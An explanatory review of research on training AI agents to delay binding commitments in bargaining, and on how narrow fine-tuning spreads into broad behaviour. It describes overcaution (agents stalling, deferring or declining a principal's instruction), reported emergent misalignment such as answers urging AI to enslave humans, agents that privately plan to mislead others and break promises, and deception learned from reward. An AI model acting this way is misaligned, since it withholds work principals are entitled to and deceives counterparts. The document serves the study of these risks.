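# Side effects of training AI agents not to commit early: passivity, exploitability and weaker promise-keeping

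## What commitment restraint is and why its side effects matter

Commitment restraint is an AI agent's trained disposition to put off binding strategic commitments until it has deliberated, even when it could make them immediately. Some researchers want advanced AI agents to have this disposition. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. A binding commitment is a move that removes or heavily penalises the agent's own later options. When bargaining with other agents, for example, an agent might sign a contract with a ruinous exit penalty, or program a successor system to refuse every offer below a fixed figure.

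The case for restraint comes from game theory, but in machine learning, training aimed at one kind of situation often changes a model's behaviour in others. An agent that has learned to hold back in high-stakes bargaining might also dither over routine decisions or treat its everyday promises as provisional. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

### The commitment race

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. Suppose one driver tears out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve or die. Giving up an option wins the game, provided that the other driver sees it happen and can still swerve.

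Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalised this to AI. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how the present options came about. Such an agent will threaten a victim that it expects to yield. It will also yield to a credible threat whenever yielding would harm it less than resisting, unless protecting its reputation matters more. Kokotajlo calls agents with these two tendencies "bullies" and "cowards". When two such agents play Chicken or divide a pie, whichever commits first can largely dictate what the other does. An agent commits first in this sense if the other has learned of its commitment before choosing, regardless of which acted earlier in time.

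So each agent gains by committing early, although the two would do better if both spent longer learning about the world and each other. Sometimes both commit in ignorance, like two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two artificial general intelligences think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The two formulas can recommend different splits, and when the systems meet years later, each classes the other's reasonable request as bullying and they are locked into war. Both commitments were defensive,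 but the systems made the mistake of fixing the details before they knew whom they would be dealing with.

DiGiovanni gives a simpler example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. In the example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. After one AI locks in its demand, some time passes before the other can verify it. During that time the other may also lock in 60%, which leaves the two successors with irrevocable claims to 120% of the resource.

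DiGiovanni doubts that making the commitment conditional is enough to solve the problem. An agent could, for example, demand 60% unless it learns that the other side has already made an incompatible commitment. But if a counterpart can see that the agent will back down when demands clash, it has a reason to make a high demand and wait. Each agent can foresee this and may keep its commitment unconditional, which restores the original problem.

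People disagree about how likely any of this is. Kokotajlo labelled his claims as strong but weakly held and was not certain that the problem is a big one. He answered two objections. The first is that clever agents would see the disaster coming. He agreed that they would weigh the value of further thought, but argued that the pull towards moving first would still make them commit sooner than they should. The second is that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people. He replied that software can bind itself far more easily than a person can, by altering its own code, and that reputation may restrain it less. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post of April 2025, argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could easily solve the problem, but within days its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The commitment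 race is a theoretical prediction about systems that do not yet exist, and the strength of the case for restraint training depends on how likely that prediction is to be right.

### What the training would look like

One way to slow the race is to limit what agents can commit to, a research direction listed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Restraint training instead leaves agents able to commit but makes them less inclined to do so early.

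A developer can train commitment restraint in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on example inputs, each paired with the answer the developer wants, and adjusts the model's internal weights to make such answers more probable. The examples would pair opportunities for an early lock-in with answers that amount to "not yet". In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or plays through whole negotiations, a scoring rule or a judge grades the results, and training makes the highly graded behaviour more frequent. The reward would favour negotiations in which the agent looked into the other side's position before binding itself, and would penalise blind lock-ins.

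To give an invented example, the fine-tuning data might include a case in which a shipping company's agent is about to negotiate with a rival's agent over a year of berths at a port. The company's manager writes: "Their agent goes live at noon. Before then, set up our replacement agent so that it can never accept less than 60% of the berths, and publish the instruction." Training favours this answer: "I haven't done this yet, because I can't see whether they have published something similar. If they have, neither agent could ever back down. I'll open by asking for 60%, which we can still revise, and I'll ask the port this morning what each side has filed. If a binding instruction still looks right after that, I'll draft it for you." Training discourages publishing the instruction at once and replying, "The instruction is live and nobody can withdraw it."

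The favoured answer opens high, sets a next step and leaves room to commit later, so it is far from timid. But it differs from the discouraged answer in several ways. It avoids taking an irreversible step in ignorance, which is the lesson the developer intends. It also declines a direct instruction, postpones something, and replaces a fixed demand with a flexible one. If every example in the data has the same shape, then "avoid irreversible steps in ignorance", "postpone" and "stay flexible" all fit the data about equally well, and the examples don't determine which lesson the model will apply in a new situation.

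Training of this sort is narrow training, meaning fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on one limited kind of task or response. A change in behaviour outside the situations that the training was meant to affect is a spillover. From the shape of the example above, and from the strategic position of an agent that waits, one can draw up a list of suspects:

- The agent may become passive, so that it defers, asks or refuses where acting would serve its principal better.
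- It may become exploitable, because a counterpart that knows it will wait can commit first and gain at its expense.
- It may slide into sycophantic concession, giving ground because of pressure or a wish to please, without a new reason or a better offer.
- It may grow unreliable about ordinary promises, the assurances that another party relies on and may release it from.
- It may put off binding commitments that would have left everyone better off.
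- It may come to describe itself differently, for instance as a hesitant or deferential sort of system, and then behave accordingly.

All six are conjectures about restraint training. Unlike the others, exploitability can arise even if the training generalises exactly as the developer intended, because an agent that reliably waits lets anyone who does not wait move first.

### CLR's warning

DiGiovanni warns in one sentence of the agenda that even if it is good, all else equal, for AIs to avoid harmful lock-in, interventions meant to prevent it "could have large and negative off-target effects". This lock-in is narrower than early commitment in general. CLR wants to keep AIs from ruling out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. The warning applies to commitment restraint by close analogy,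 because CLR expects hasty and crude commitments to be among the main things that rule out such improvements.

Excessive delay is the most natural candidate for an off-target effect. An over-restrained agent would postpone some commitments that make conflict less destructive, and the agenda gives two reasons why their timing may matter. First, an agent that waits could lose the chance to use a safe Pareto improvement if one side's moving first makes it harder to give the parties an incentive to adopt it. Second, one kind of improvement, in which an agent takes on an extra goal so that threats fall on something harmless, arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. DiGiovanni treats both points as open research questions, but if either holds, telling an agent to think longer before making these commitments is bad advice.

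Ordinary cooperation can suffer too. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a setting in which agents propose a joint plan that binds them only if every agent agrees to it. If any agent declines, all of them go back to acting without restrictions. In this setting, an agent trained to delay commitment blocks the plan for everyone by default.

CLR responds to its own warning by targeting narrow capability failures rather than broad patterns of bargaining behaviour. Hardly anyone would defend the failures on its list. In one, a model neglects to gather relevant information before a high-stakes decision, although it has the time, the tools and a clear reason to do so. In another, a model that has been given the definition of a safe Pareto improvement gives objectively wrong answers about what qualifies, or rejects one because of a plain error about other parties' incentives.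 Correcting such mistakes need not change how hard the model bargains, but making it generally more accommodating or generally slower very likely would. DiGiovanni points out elsewhere in the agenda that changing an agent's demands can backfire in either direction, because higher demands make conflict more likely and lower ones make the agent more exploitable.

It is so far only a sensible precaution. The agenda gives no estimate of how large the off-target effects might be, and its plan is to share the resulting data with safety teams at AI companies and work out interventions with them. CLR's follow-up, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), is a guide to evaluating models for these failures and does not describe a training experiment.

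### The state of direct evidence

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model to delay binding commitments and then measured what else changed. Some work uses similar terms for a different problem. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), for example, is about agents that settle on an interpretation of a problem before they gather or use evidence that would change their path. This is a failure of inquiry by a single agent, which has no counterpart and makes no binding commitment.

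Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, where they trained a different bargaining disposition and checked for side effects. They wanted the model to react to "give in or I'll burn $100 of my own money" exactly as it would to an equally costly threat against its principal, so that threateners could switch to the harmless version without losing leverage. In their fine-tuning experiments, they trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on another 32. To teach the model where the new behaviour should stop, they also trained it on ordinary threats, to preserve its usual responses, and on pointless ones that it should resist, such as a threat to spend the money on pineapple pizzas.

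To test for spillover, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The fine-tuned model's probability of intervening shifted by about nine percentage points on average. A method that used separate prompts to detect and translate each threat, without changing the model's weights, produced shifts of one to five points. Fine-tuning barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The nine-point figure is a rough conversion from a squared error, and the training may account for only part of it because the fine-tuned model was also given a prompt explaining the surrogate goal.

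This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a bargaining disposition narrow, but the evidence comes from one model, fine-tuned in April 2024 and far weaker than the agents of late 2026. The disposition also applies only when someone makes a threat, whereas a habit of waiting could affect behavior in almost any situation. Oesterheld and colleagues did not test for passivity or promise-keeping, and they left to future work how much other agents could extract from the trained one.

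Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, studied a game in which one agent asks for money and another, told to keep as much as possible of a $100 endowment, decides how much to give. They fine-tuned the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 benign persuasive dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader and so almost never turned anyone down. When holding the money, the original model gave away 12% of its endowment and the fine-tuned one gave away 84%. The researchers then did the opposite, training an even smaller model on 842 turns in which strong holders gave nothing, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%.

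The lack of refusals in the persuasion data seems to have mattered as much as what the data contained. However, Sadab and colleagues ran no comparison with a persuasion dataset that included refusals, and the large loss comes from one model and one training recipe. The game also scores every gift as a loss, so it cannot show whether the model trained on refusals would still grant a request that it should grant. By inference, restraint training has the same weakness, because a dataset in which the right answer is always "not yet" never shows the model a timely "yes" or a flat "no".

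Training models to succeed in negotiation seems to make them firmer. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable" from 3% to 23% in a Craigslist bargaining environment, and from 2% to 43% in a job-interview one. These phrases are not binding commitments, since an agent can still retreat from a "final offer". Still, a developer who trains a model both to bargain profitably and to hold off from committing may find that the two kinds of training conflict. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded bargaining agents only for their own gains also made them more deceptive, although nothing in the reward favoured deception and the training included a term to keep them close to the original model.

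Any future test of promise-keeping will also need a model without restraint training for comparison, because such models already break their promises often. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that nine frontier models without this training departed from their publicly announced actions in about 56.6% of scenarios.

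## How narrow training changes broad behaviour

If the examples in a restraint dataset fit several lessons equally well, the data alone can't determine which one a model learns. Researchers have studied this closely for code. A model that had learned to write insecure programs also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers who found this called it emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow flawed task.

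These experiments trained models on flawed tasks. Restraint is not a flawed task, so applying the results to it is an inference from a similar case. The strength of that inference depends largely on whether the effects of narrow training spread only when the data is harmful, and some newer experiments offer evidence on this.

### The insecure-code experiments

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was only code with a security hole, without any comment or warning. On new tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the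 answers for harm and coherence. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some said AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers selected the questions, so these figures do not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

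Three comparison models help narrow down the cause. One learned from secure code, another learned to stop refusing harmful requests, and the third learned from the same insecure code, but with a user who had explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes. None of them became misaligned in a similar way to the original insecure-code model. The third is the most informative because only the request around the code had changed. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's implied intent in the examples matters, as well as the content of its answers. A technique called inoculation prompting makes use of this.

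The same could hold for restraint. In the shipping example, the favoured answer disregarded a direct order from the manager. If the manager had written "check first whether this is wise", the same answer would have followed the order. This suggests that an agent could learn different attitudes towards its principal from two restraint datasets with identical answers.

The amount of misalignment also depended on the format of the question. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, every insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers, including models that had seemed unaffected when asked the ordinary questions. They separately trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model told to be evil, and the misalignment was again strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training data. A developer who checks a restrained agent for passivity with a few casual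 chat questions could therefore miss a change that shows up in negotiation logs.

Stopping the training early did not seem likely to prevent the misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested an open-weight coding model every ten training steps and found no simple cut-off at which it had fully learned the coding habit without the misalignment. The effect also appeared in a model that had only learned to predict text before the narrow training, so it does not depend on the safety training that companies give their finished models.

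### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of GPT-4o to find out why training in a coding habit also leads a model to express opinions about enslaving humans. The effect was not specific to code. Training on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice did so slightly more than cartoonish errors. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already contained some representation of misalignment and that training only had to strengthen it.

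To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each active on only some kinds of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. They tested each by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's activity and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Ten features stood out, and the most powerful of them responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others track sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

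A persona here is a set of traits that tend to occur together in a model's behaviour, as in a human character. Wang and colleagues propose that a model picks up many personas during pre-training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In their account, training on bad advice then strengthens whichever personas make bad advice more likely, including their other traits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open-weight models. After training on harmful advice, features for sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" characters became more active, while features for refusal and the assistant's own identity became less active. In one model, steering a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Only a fifth of the hand-picked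 features could induce misalignment, but randomly chosen ones almost never did. These results are good evidence that harmful personas exist inside these models and affect what they do. Neither team looked for a hesitant or deferential persona, which restraint training might strengthen.

The misalignment also took little further training to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, almost no misalignment remained. Training on the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the misalignment rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

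The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Benign data from another field had removed the spread to other behaviour but left more of the narrow habit in place. This matters for restraint because a developer may want to keep the narrow habit without the spread, though so far the evidence comes from one model and an unwanted habit.

The quick repair may not generalise. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and later risky training failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They used a different model and dataset from Wang's,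 so their result does not refute the GPT-4o repair. Still, cautious answers tend to be longer, so developers have a reason to match the lengths of "not yet" answers and any examples they add to balance them.

Mixing in good examples from the start also works, up to a point. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the examples were bad for health advice, and three quarters for code. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. A clean result on a behavioural test therefore doesn't show that training left the model's other dispositions unchanged.

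### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained only on examples of a narrow habit can learn just that habit, but learns a general version more easily. Models trained on different harmful datasets converged on an internal representation of general misalignment, and the narrow behaviour had a separate representation. To make a model learn the narrow behaviour, the researchers had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

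Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution achieves a lower loss (a smaller error on the training objective) than the narrow one. It also holds up better when perturbed and has more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pre-training data. These differences help explain why ordinary fine-tuning tends to arrive at the general solution.

Restraint training may generalise in the same way, though this is conjecture. A model must learn to detect three conditions to follow the rule "postpone a commitment if it is irreversible, strategic and made in ignorance", but none to follow the rule "postpone". If broad habits are generally easier to learn than conditional ones, restraint training will drift towards plain hesitation unless something in the data penalises it. There are reasons to doubt this. General misalignment may be unusually easy to learn because villains are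 so common in what people write. Developers have also trained assistants heavily to answer promptly, and a general habit of stalling would have to overcome that training.

Soligo and colleagues mention that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, so any list of restraint's likely side effects that is based on intuition, including the list of six above, deserves some scepticism.

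### Whether harmless data can do the same

The training data discussed so far contained wrong or dangerous answers. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) used harmless data. He had noticed that misaligned models, when asked about their tastes, favour music, art and atmospheres that most people dislike. To test the reverse, he trained GPT-4.1 on answers to open-ended questions about taste in which the assistant always named something unpopular, then gave it the standard misalignment questions. On average, 15.9% of its answers were misaligned.

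A dataset of popular preferences, with the same questions and equally forceful answers, produced notably less misalignment. The effect persisted when the assistant explained its taste at length or expressed it mildly, and it also appeared in a Qwen model. Woodruff drew on the tastes of misaligned models when choosing the preferences, so those models slightly influenced the data, but a different model, which was not told to misbehave, wrote the questions and answers.

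Readers of Woodruff's post fairly objected that the model may have learned to say unpopular things, some of which are also evil. One suggested checking how the model handles opinions that are unpopular but decent. Another wondered whether the result would hold if the assistant confessed its odd tastes sheepishly, since somebody who is embarrassed to like a terrible band is a different character from somebody who smirks while praising it. The post does not settle either point. Tone could also matter when training restraint. A brisk "I'll check the filings first" and an apologetic "I'm so sorry, I'm not comfortable deciding this" both postpone the decision, but they might well teach the model different things.

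The research group behind the insecure-code work also ran an experiment in which they added 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer, to a model's training data. The facts all fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified itself as him, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, the senior author of the insecure-code work. No single fact would have worried a reviewer, but together they described Hitler. Similarly, a reviewer who approves restraint examples one by one could miss the character they describe together.

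*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) comes closest to bargaining. Kumar and colleagues trained models on documents about other people rather than on examples of how to behave. From 1,625 realistic scenarios of AI use, they generated four matched sets of documents, such as articles, policy briefs and forum threads, and fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set. The sets describe the same tasks but attribute different motives to the people who use AI assistants. In the "prosocial" set users mostly want to help others, and in the "antisocial" set they mostly want to exploit them. The other two sets, about legitimate self-advancement and about simply finishing the task, served as controls.

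The models then played a trust game. The model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player, the amount triples on the way, and the other player may return a share. With no information about the other player, the antisocial models expected less back than the prosocial ones and sent less to people. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had exploited people, the prosocial models still sent $4.30 and the antisocial ones $0.08. When a random device with the same record decided the return, the antisocial models sent $7.19. They had become suspicious of people in particular, rather than just less willing to part with money.

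The effects on cooperation were larger. Five agents shared a simulated lake, where the fish stock doubled each month up to a maximum and everyone lost if the group overfished. Five copies of the original model sustained the stock for the full 12 months. When an antisocial agent replaced one of them, none of the 15 groups lasted that long, and the average group survived 3.7 months. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of the 15 groups reached the end. In every run, the antisocial agent planned in its private notes to mislead the others. In the months after it had promised to keep to a limit, it exceeded that limit 82% of the time.

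The antisocial documents mostly concern users, not assistants, and a version that suppressed descriptions of assistant behaviour ruined the lake just as reliably. Beliefs shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text. Antisocial training did not always reduce trust, however. Without a record of the other player, even the antisocial Qwen models sent more in the trust game than the original model did. A second model, OLMo, reproduced most of the main findings but differed on several details of the trust game.

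This suggests that restraint training could cause side effects through the scenarios it uses, regardless of which answers it favours. A dataset about premature commitment will contain many counterparts who may already have committed to a demand, or who will exploit an agent that acts carelessly. A model could learn from it that other agents are usually greedy. This is conjecture, but *Social Priors* shows that a model's view of other people can change its promises and its willingness to cooperate. A developer could avoid the problem by including plenty of counterparts who deal fairly.

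Some kinds of training data change broad behaviour less than others. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written web documents that strongly activated the harmful persona features, mostly tales of villains and domination. This did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had turned it into questions and answers. Restraint data would probably also take the form of questions and answers, mostly written by a language model.

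### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general account of these results. It compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. The model learns these characters in pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this account, training on a new example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question. One can therefore predict the example's effect by asking what that character would be like.

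Somebody who adds security holes to a program without saying so is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on insecure code shifts the Assistant toward those traits. Writing the same code because a student asked for it is just being helpful. The account also explains cases with no moral content. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

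*The Persona Selection Model* also states the idea in terms of probability. Pre-training leaves the model with a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example raises the weight of the Assistants that would have given the trained answer and lowers the weight of those that would not. This has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one.

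As an invented example of what this could mean for restraint, suppose there are only three characters. The prudent one, with a starting weight of 0.5, postpones a commitment when there is something worth finding out first. The indecisive one, with a starting weight of 0.2, postpones nearly everything. The accommodating one, with a starting weight of 0.3, avoids taking a firm position against anyone.

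The developer now trains on five examples of pure deferral, in which the answer puts the decision off and does nothing else. Say that the prudent character would give such an answer with probability 0.5, since it would often go and look something up or just decide. The indecisive one would give it with probability 0.8 and the accommodating one with 0.6. After five examples the unscaled weights are:

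- prudent: 0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.0156
- indecisive: 0.2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.0655
- accommodating: 0.3 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.0233

These sum to about 0.1045, and dividing each by that total gives 0.15, 0.63 and 0.22. The indecisive character has gone from least likely to most likely, although the prudent character could also have produced every answer in the data.

The developer could instead start again from the original weights and train on two contrast examples, which are cases where the right answer is to decide, refuse, promise or keep one's word. In one, the port offers good terms that expire tonight and that either side can cancel later, and the agent accepts. In the other, the rival demands 70% of the berths without giving a reason, and the agent refuses. If the three characters give such answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, two examples are enough to bring their weights to about 0.92, 0.01 and 0.08.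 If the developer uses all seven examples, the prudent character ends up with a weight of 0.78.

| Character | Starting weight | After five deferrals | After two contrast examples | After all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Indecisive | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Accommodating | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The contrast examples have a large effect because the two characters differ sharply in how likely they are to produce them. A deferral is only 1.6 times as probable from the indecisive character as from the prudent one, whereas a timely decision is eight times as probable from the prudent one. In this setup, one contrast example therefore outweighs four deferrals.

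These numbers are all made up, and training is not literally Bayesian updating. A model learns through many small adjustments to its weights, and the size of those adjustments and the format of the data affect the result. The calculation also considers only three characters, but a real model is not limited to three. It treats each deferral as new evidence, even though five near-copies of one scenario would provide little more evidence than one.

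Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant's character explains everything a model does, or that it stays the same across contexts. It is also much easier to say what sort of person would give an answer after seeing how the model turned out. For example, few people would have predicted beforehand that somebody who likes bad music is probably malicious.

### Persona-model collapse and distance from the training data

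Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart, so that the characters blur and become unstable. Under the persona selection model, by contrast, the characters stay intact and the Assistant becomes more like the harmful ones.

In one study, models answered a 30-item moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, their answers moved toward the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19% before training. A measure of how consistently a model answers the same question in the same role also dropped by 75% on average across four models. General knowledge scores did not clearly fall, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly. In the one model whose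 internals were examined, the representations of different characters varied along fewer dimensions after the insecure-code training, mostly in the final layers.

However, models trained on harmless, secure code also lost 60% of their consistency, so most of the instability seems to come from fine-tuning of this kind in general. In the open-weight Qwen3 model, the coherence of ordinary answers fell from 99 out of 100 to 46 after training on secure code, slightly lower than after insecure code. This suggests that the training settings were too harsh for that model. With gentler settings and other datasets, harmful training still reduced consistency by 38 to 47%, compared with 26% for harmless training. Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and persona selection can occur together.

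If training had selected an indecisive character, a restrained agent would dither in a recognisably similar way across tasks. If training had instead made the model less able to keep a consistent character, the agent might hold firm in one run and yield in another, with the same counterpart and the same offer. A single average score for passivity would hide this variation, so a test would need to repeat each situation many times. The secure-code result also means that fine-tuning itself could cause some loss of consistency, whatever the restraint examples contain.

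Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that personas are the right explanation. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question was from the average for the training questions. Questions closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harm, because they averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported whichever layer gave the best result. Still, the prediction can be made before any training.

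Changing the format of the data while keeping its content also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and Woodruff's musical tastes as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

Their argument against personas is that a model instructed to act evil shows no such link between distance and harm. The average correlation is only −0.08, but individual models range from −0.66 to +0.69. In the model at −0.66, the instruction produced about the same pattern as the training had. The persona selection model also allows the Assistant's character to vary with context, so a darker character that appears mainly near the training data would not contradict it.

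In *Social Priors*, Kumar and colleagues found that their antisocial models had drifted away from the usual Assistant character, as one would expect from a persona account. But this drift explained little of the change in behaviour. Limiting it hardly changed how much money the models sent, and steering them along a combined persona direction changed the amount by at most nine cents.

### Which traits would travel with restraint

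None of these accounts yet predicts which traits a model would pick up along with restraint. A prediction from the persona selection model would depend on how strongly a given model associates "not yet" with prudence, with indecision and with a wish to please, and nobody has measured those associations. Persona-model collapse describes how stable a character is and doesn't predict which traits will change. Li and colleagues' distance measure can rank questions by how much training is likely to affect them, but they tested it only on harmful answers and only with fine-tuning on written examples, not with reinforcement learning.

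Most of the evidence also comes from data that a competent, well-meaning assistant would never produce. A good assistant sometimes has sound reasons to say "not yet", so examples of restraint need not conflict with the character developers have already trained. The secure-code and good-advice controls, which caused little or no misalignment, may therefore be a better comparison than the insecure code. But those experiments did not measure hesitation or readiness to give way, and a model could acquire either without giving any malicious answers.

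Woodruff first found that misaligned models share certain tastes, and only then trained models on those tastes. Researchers could likewise prompt or steer existing models to be indecisive, accommodating or prudent, and record how often each kind postpones a binding commitment and in what words. That would replace the invented probabilities in the example above with measured ones. The distance check is easier still, since it needs only the untrained model, the restraint data and a varied list of everyday requests. If requests to book a meeting room or approve a routine refund lie close to the restraint examples, those requests are the first ones to test for stalling in the trained agent.

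## Changes in how the model sees itself

Restraint training could also affect how a model handles routine refunds by changing how it sees itself. A model trained on many cases of holding back may come to represent itself as an agent that holds back, and then act that way in settings the training never covered. In the persona selection model, the Assistant's character produces both its behavior and its answers to questions about itself, so those answers need not influence its behavior. The explanation here assumes that the self-description, or some internal representation behind it, does influence behavior, but it does not require the model to be conscious.

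Experiments provide fairly good evidence that fine-tuned models can describe dispositions that nobody described to them. The evidence that these descriptions then change the models' behaviour is much weaker.

### Three lessons from the same examples

Thousands of answers like the one in the shipping example would also fit several conclusions about the agent giving them. It may weigh irreversible steps carefully, it may not be competent to decide, or it may not be bound by its word, since everything it says stays open to revision.

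Two hypothetical everyday cases illustrate the difference. In one, a customer asks for a $40 refund that company policy clearly allows. In the other, the agent has promised a haulier to hold a loading slot until Friday, and on Thursday another firm offers more money for it.

| What the model learns about itself | The refund | The loading slot |
|---|---|---|
| "I weigh irreversible steps carefully" | Approves it | Keeps it for the haulier |
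| "I am not competent to decide" | Passes it to a manager | Asks a manager what to do |
| "My word does not bind me" | Approves it | Gives it to the higher bidder |

The developer wants only the careful agent, and the wording of the training examples may again affect which kind of agent the model takes itself to be. Tying the delay to a missing fact suggests care, while "I'd rather leave this one to you" suggests incompetence. If the whole dataset repeats a stock phrase about keeping everything revisable, that suggests the agent's assurances mean little. All of this is conjecture.

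Anthropic has a similar worry about its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. It says that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. For example, if Claude were taught to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about meeting that person's needs.

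In this example, the harm comes from the unusual cases, since recommending a therapist to somebody who needs one does not reflect badly on the adviser. By analogy, a restraint dataset would be most dangerous where it rewards waiting that plainly hurts the principal, because self-protection is then the best remaining explanation for the delay. Askell and colleagues present the claim behind the therapist example as Anthropic's current understanding and use it to argue for explaining rules to the model. They give no measurements, so the claim rests on a developer's reasoning, informed by experience of training such models.

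### Models that describe what nobody told them

The main experiments on this come from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models on examples that displayed a disposition without naming it. In one setting, the model learned to make risky economic choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Asked afterwards how it tends to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", as Lindsey recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

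Risk-seeking is the closest of these dispositions to restraint, because both are attitudes a model can learn from choices alone. If the result carries over, an agent trained only on "not yet" answers might call itself cautious or indecisive, even though neither word appeared in its training data.

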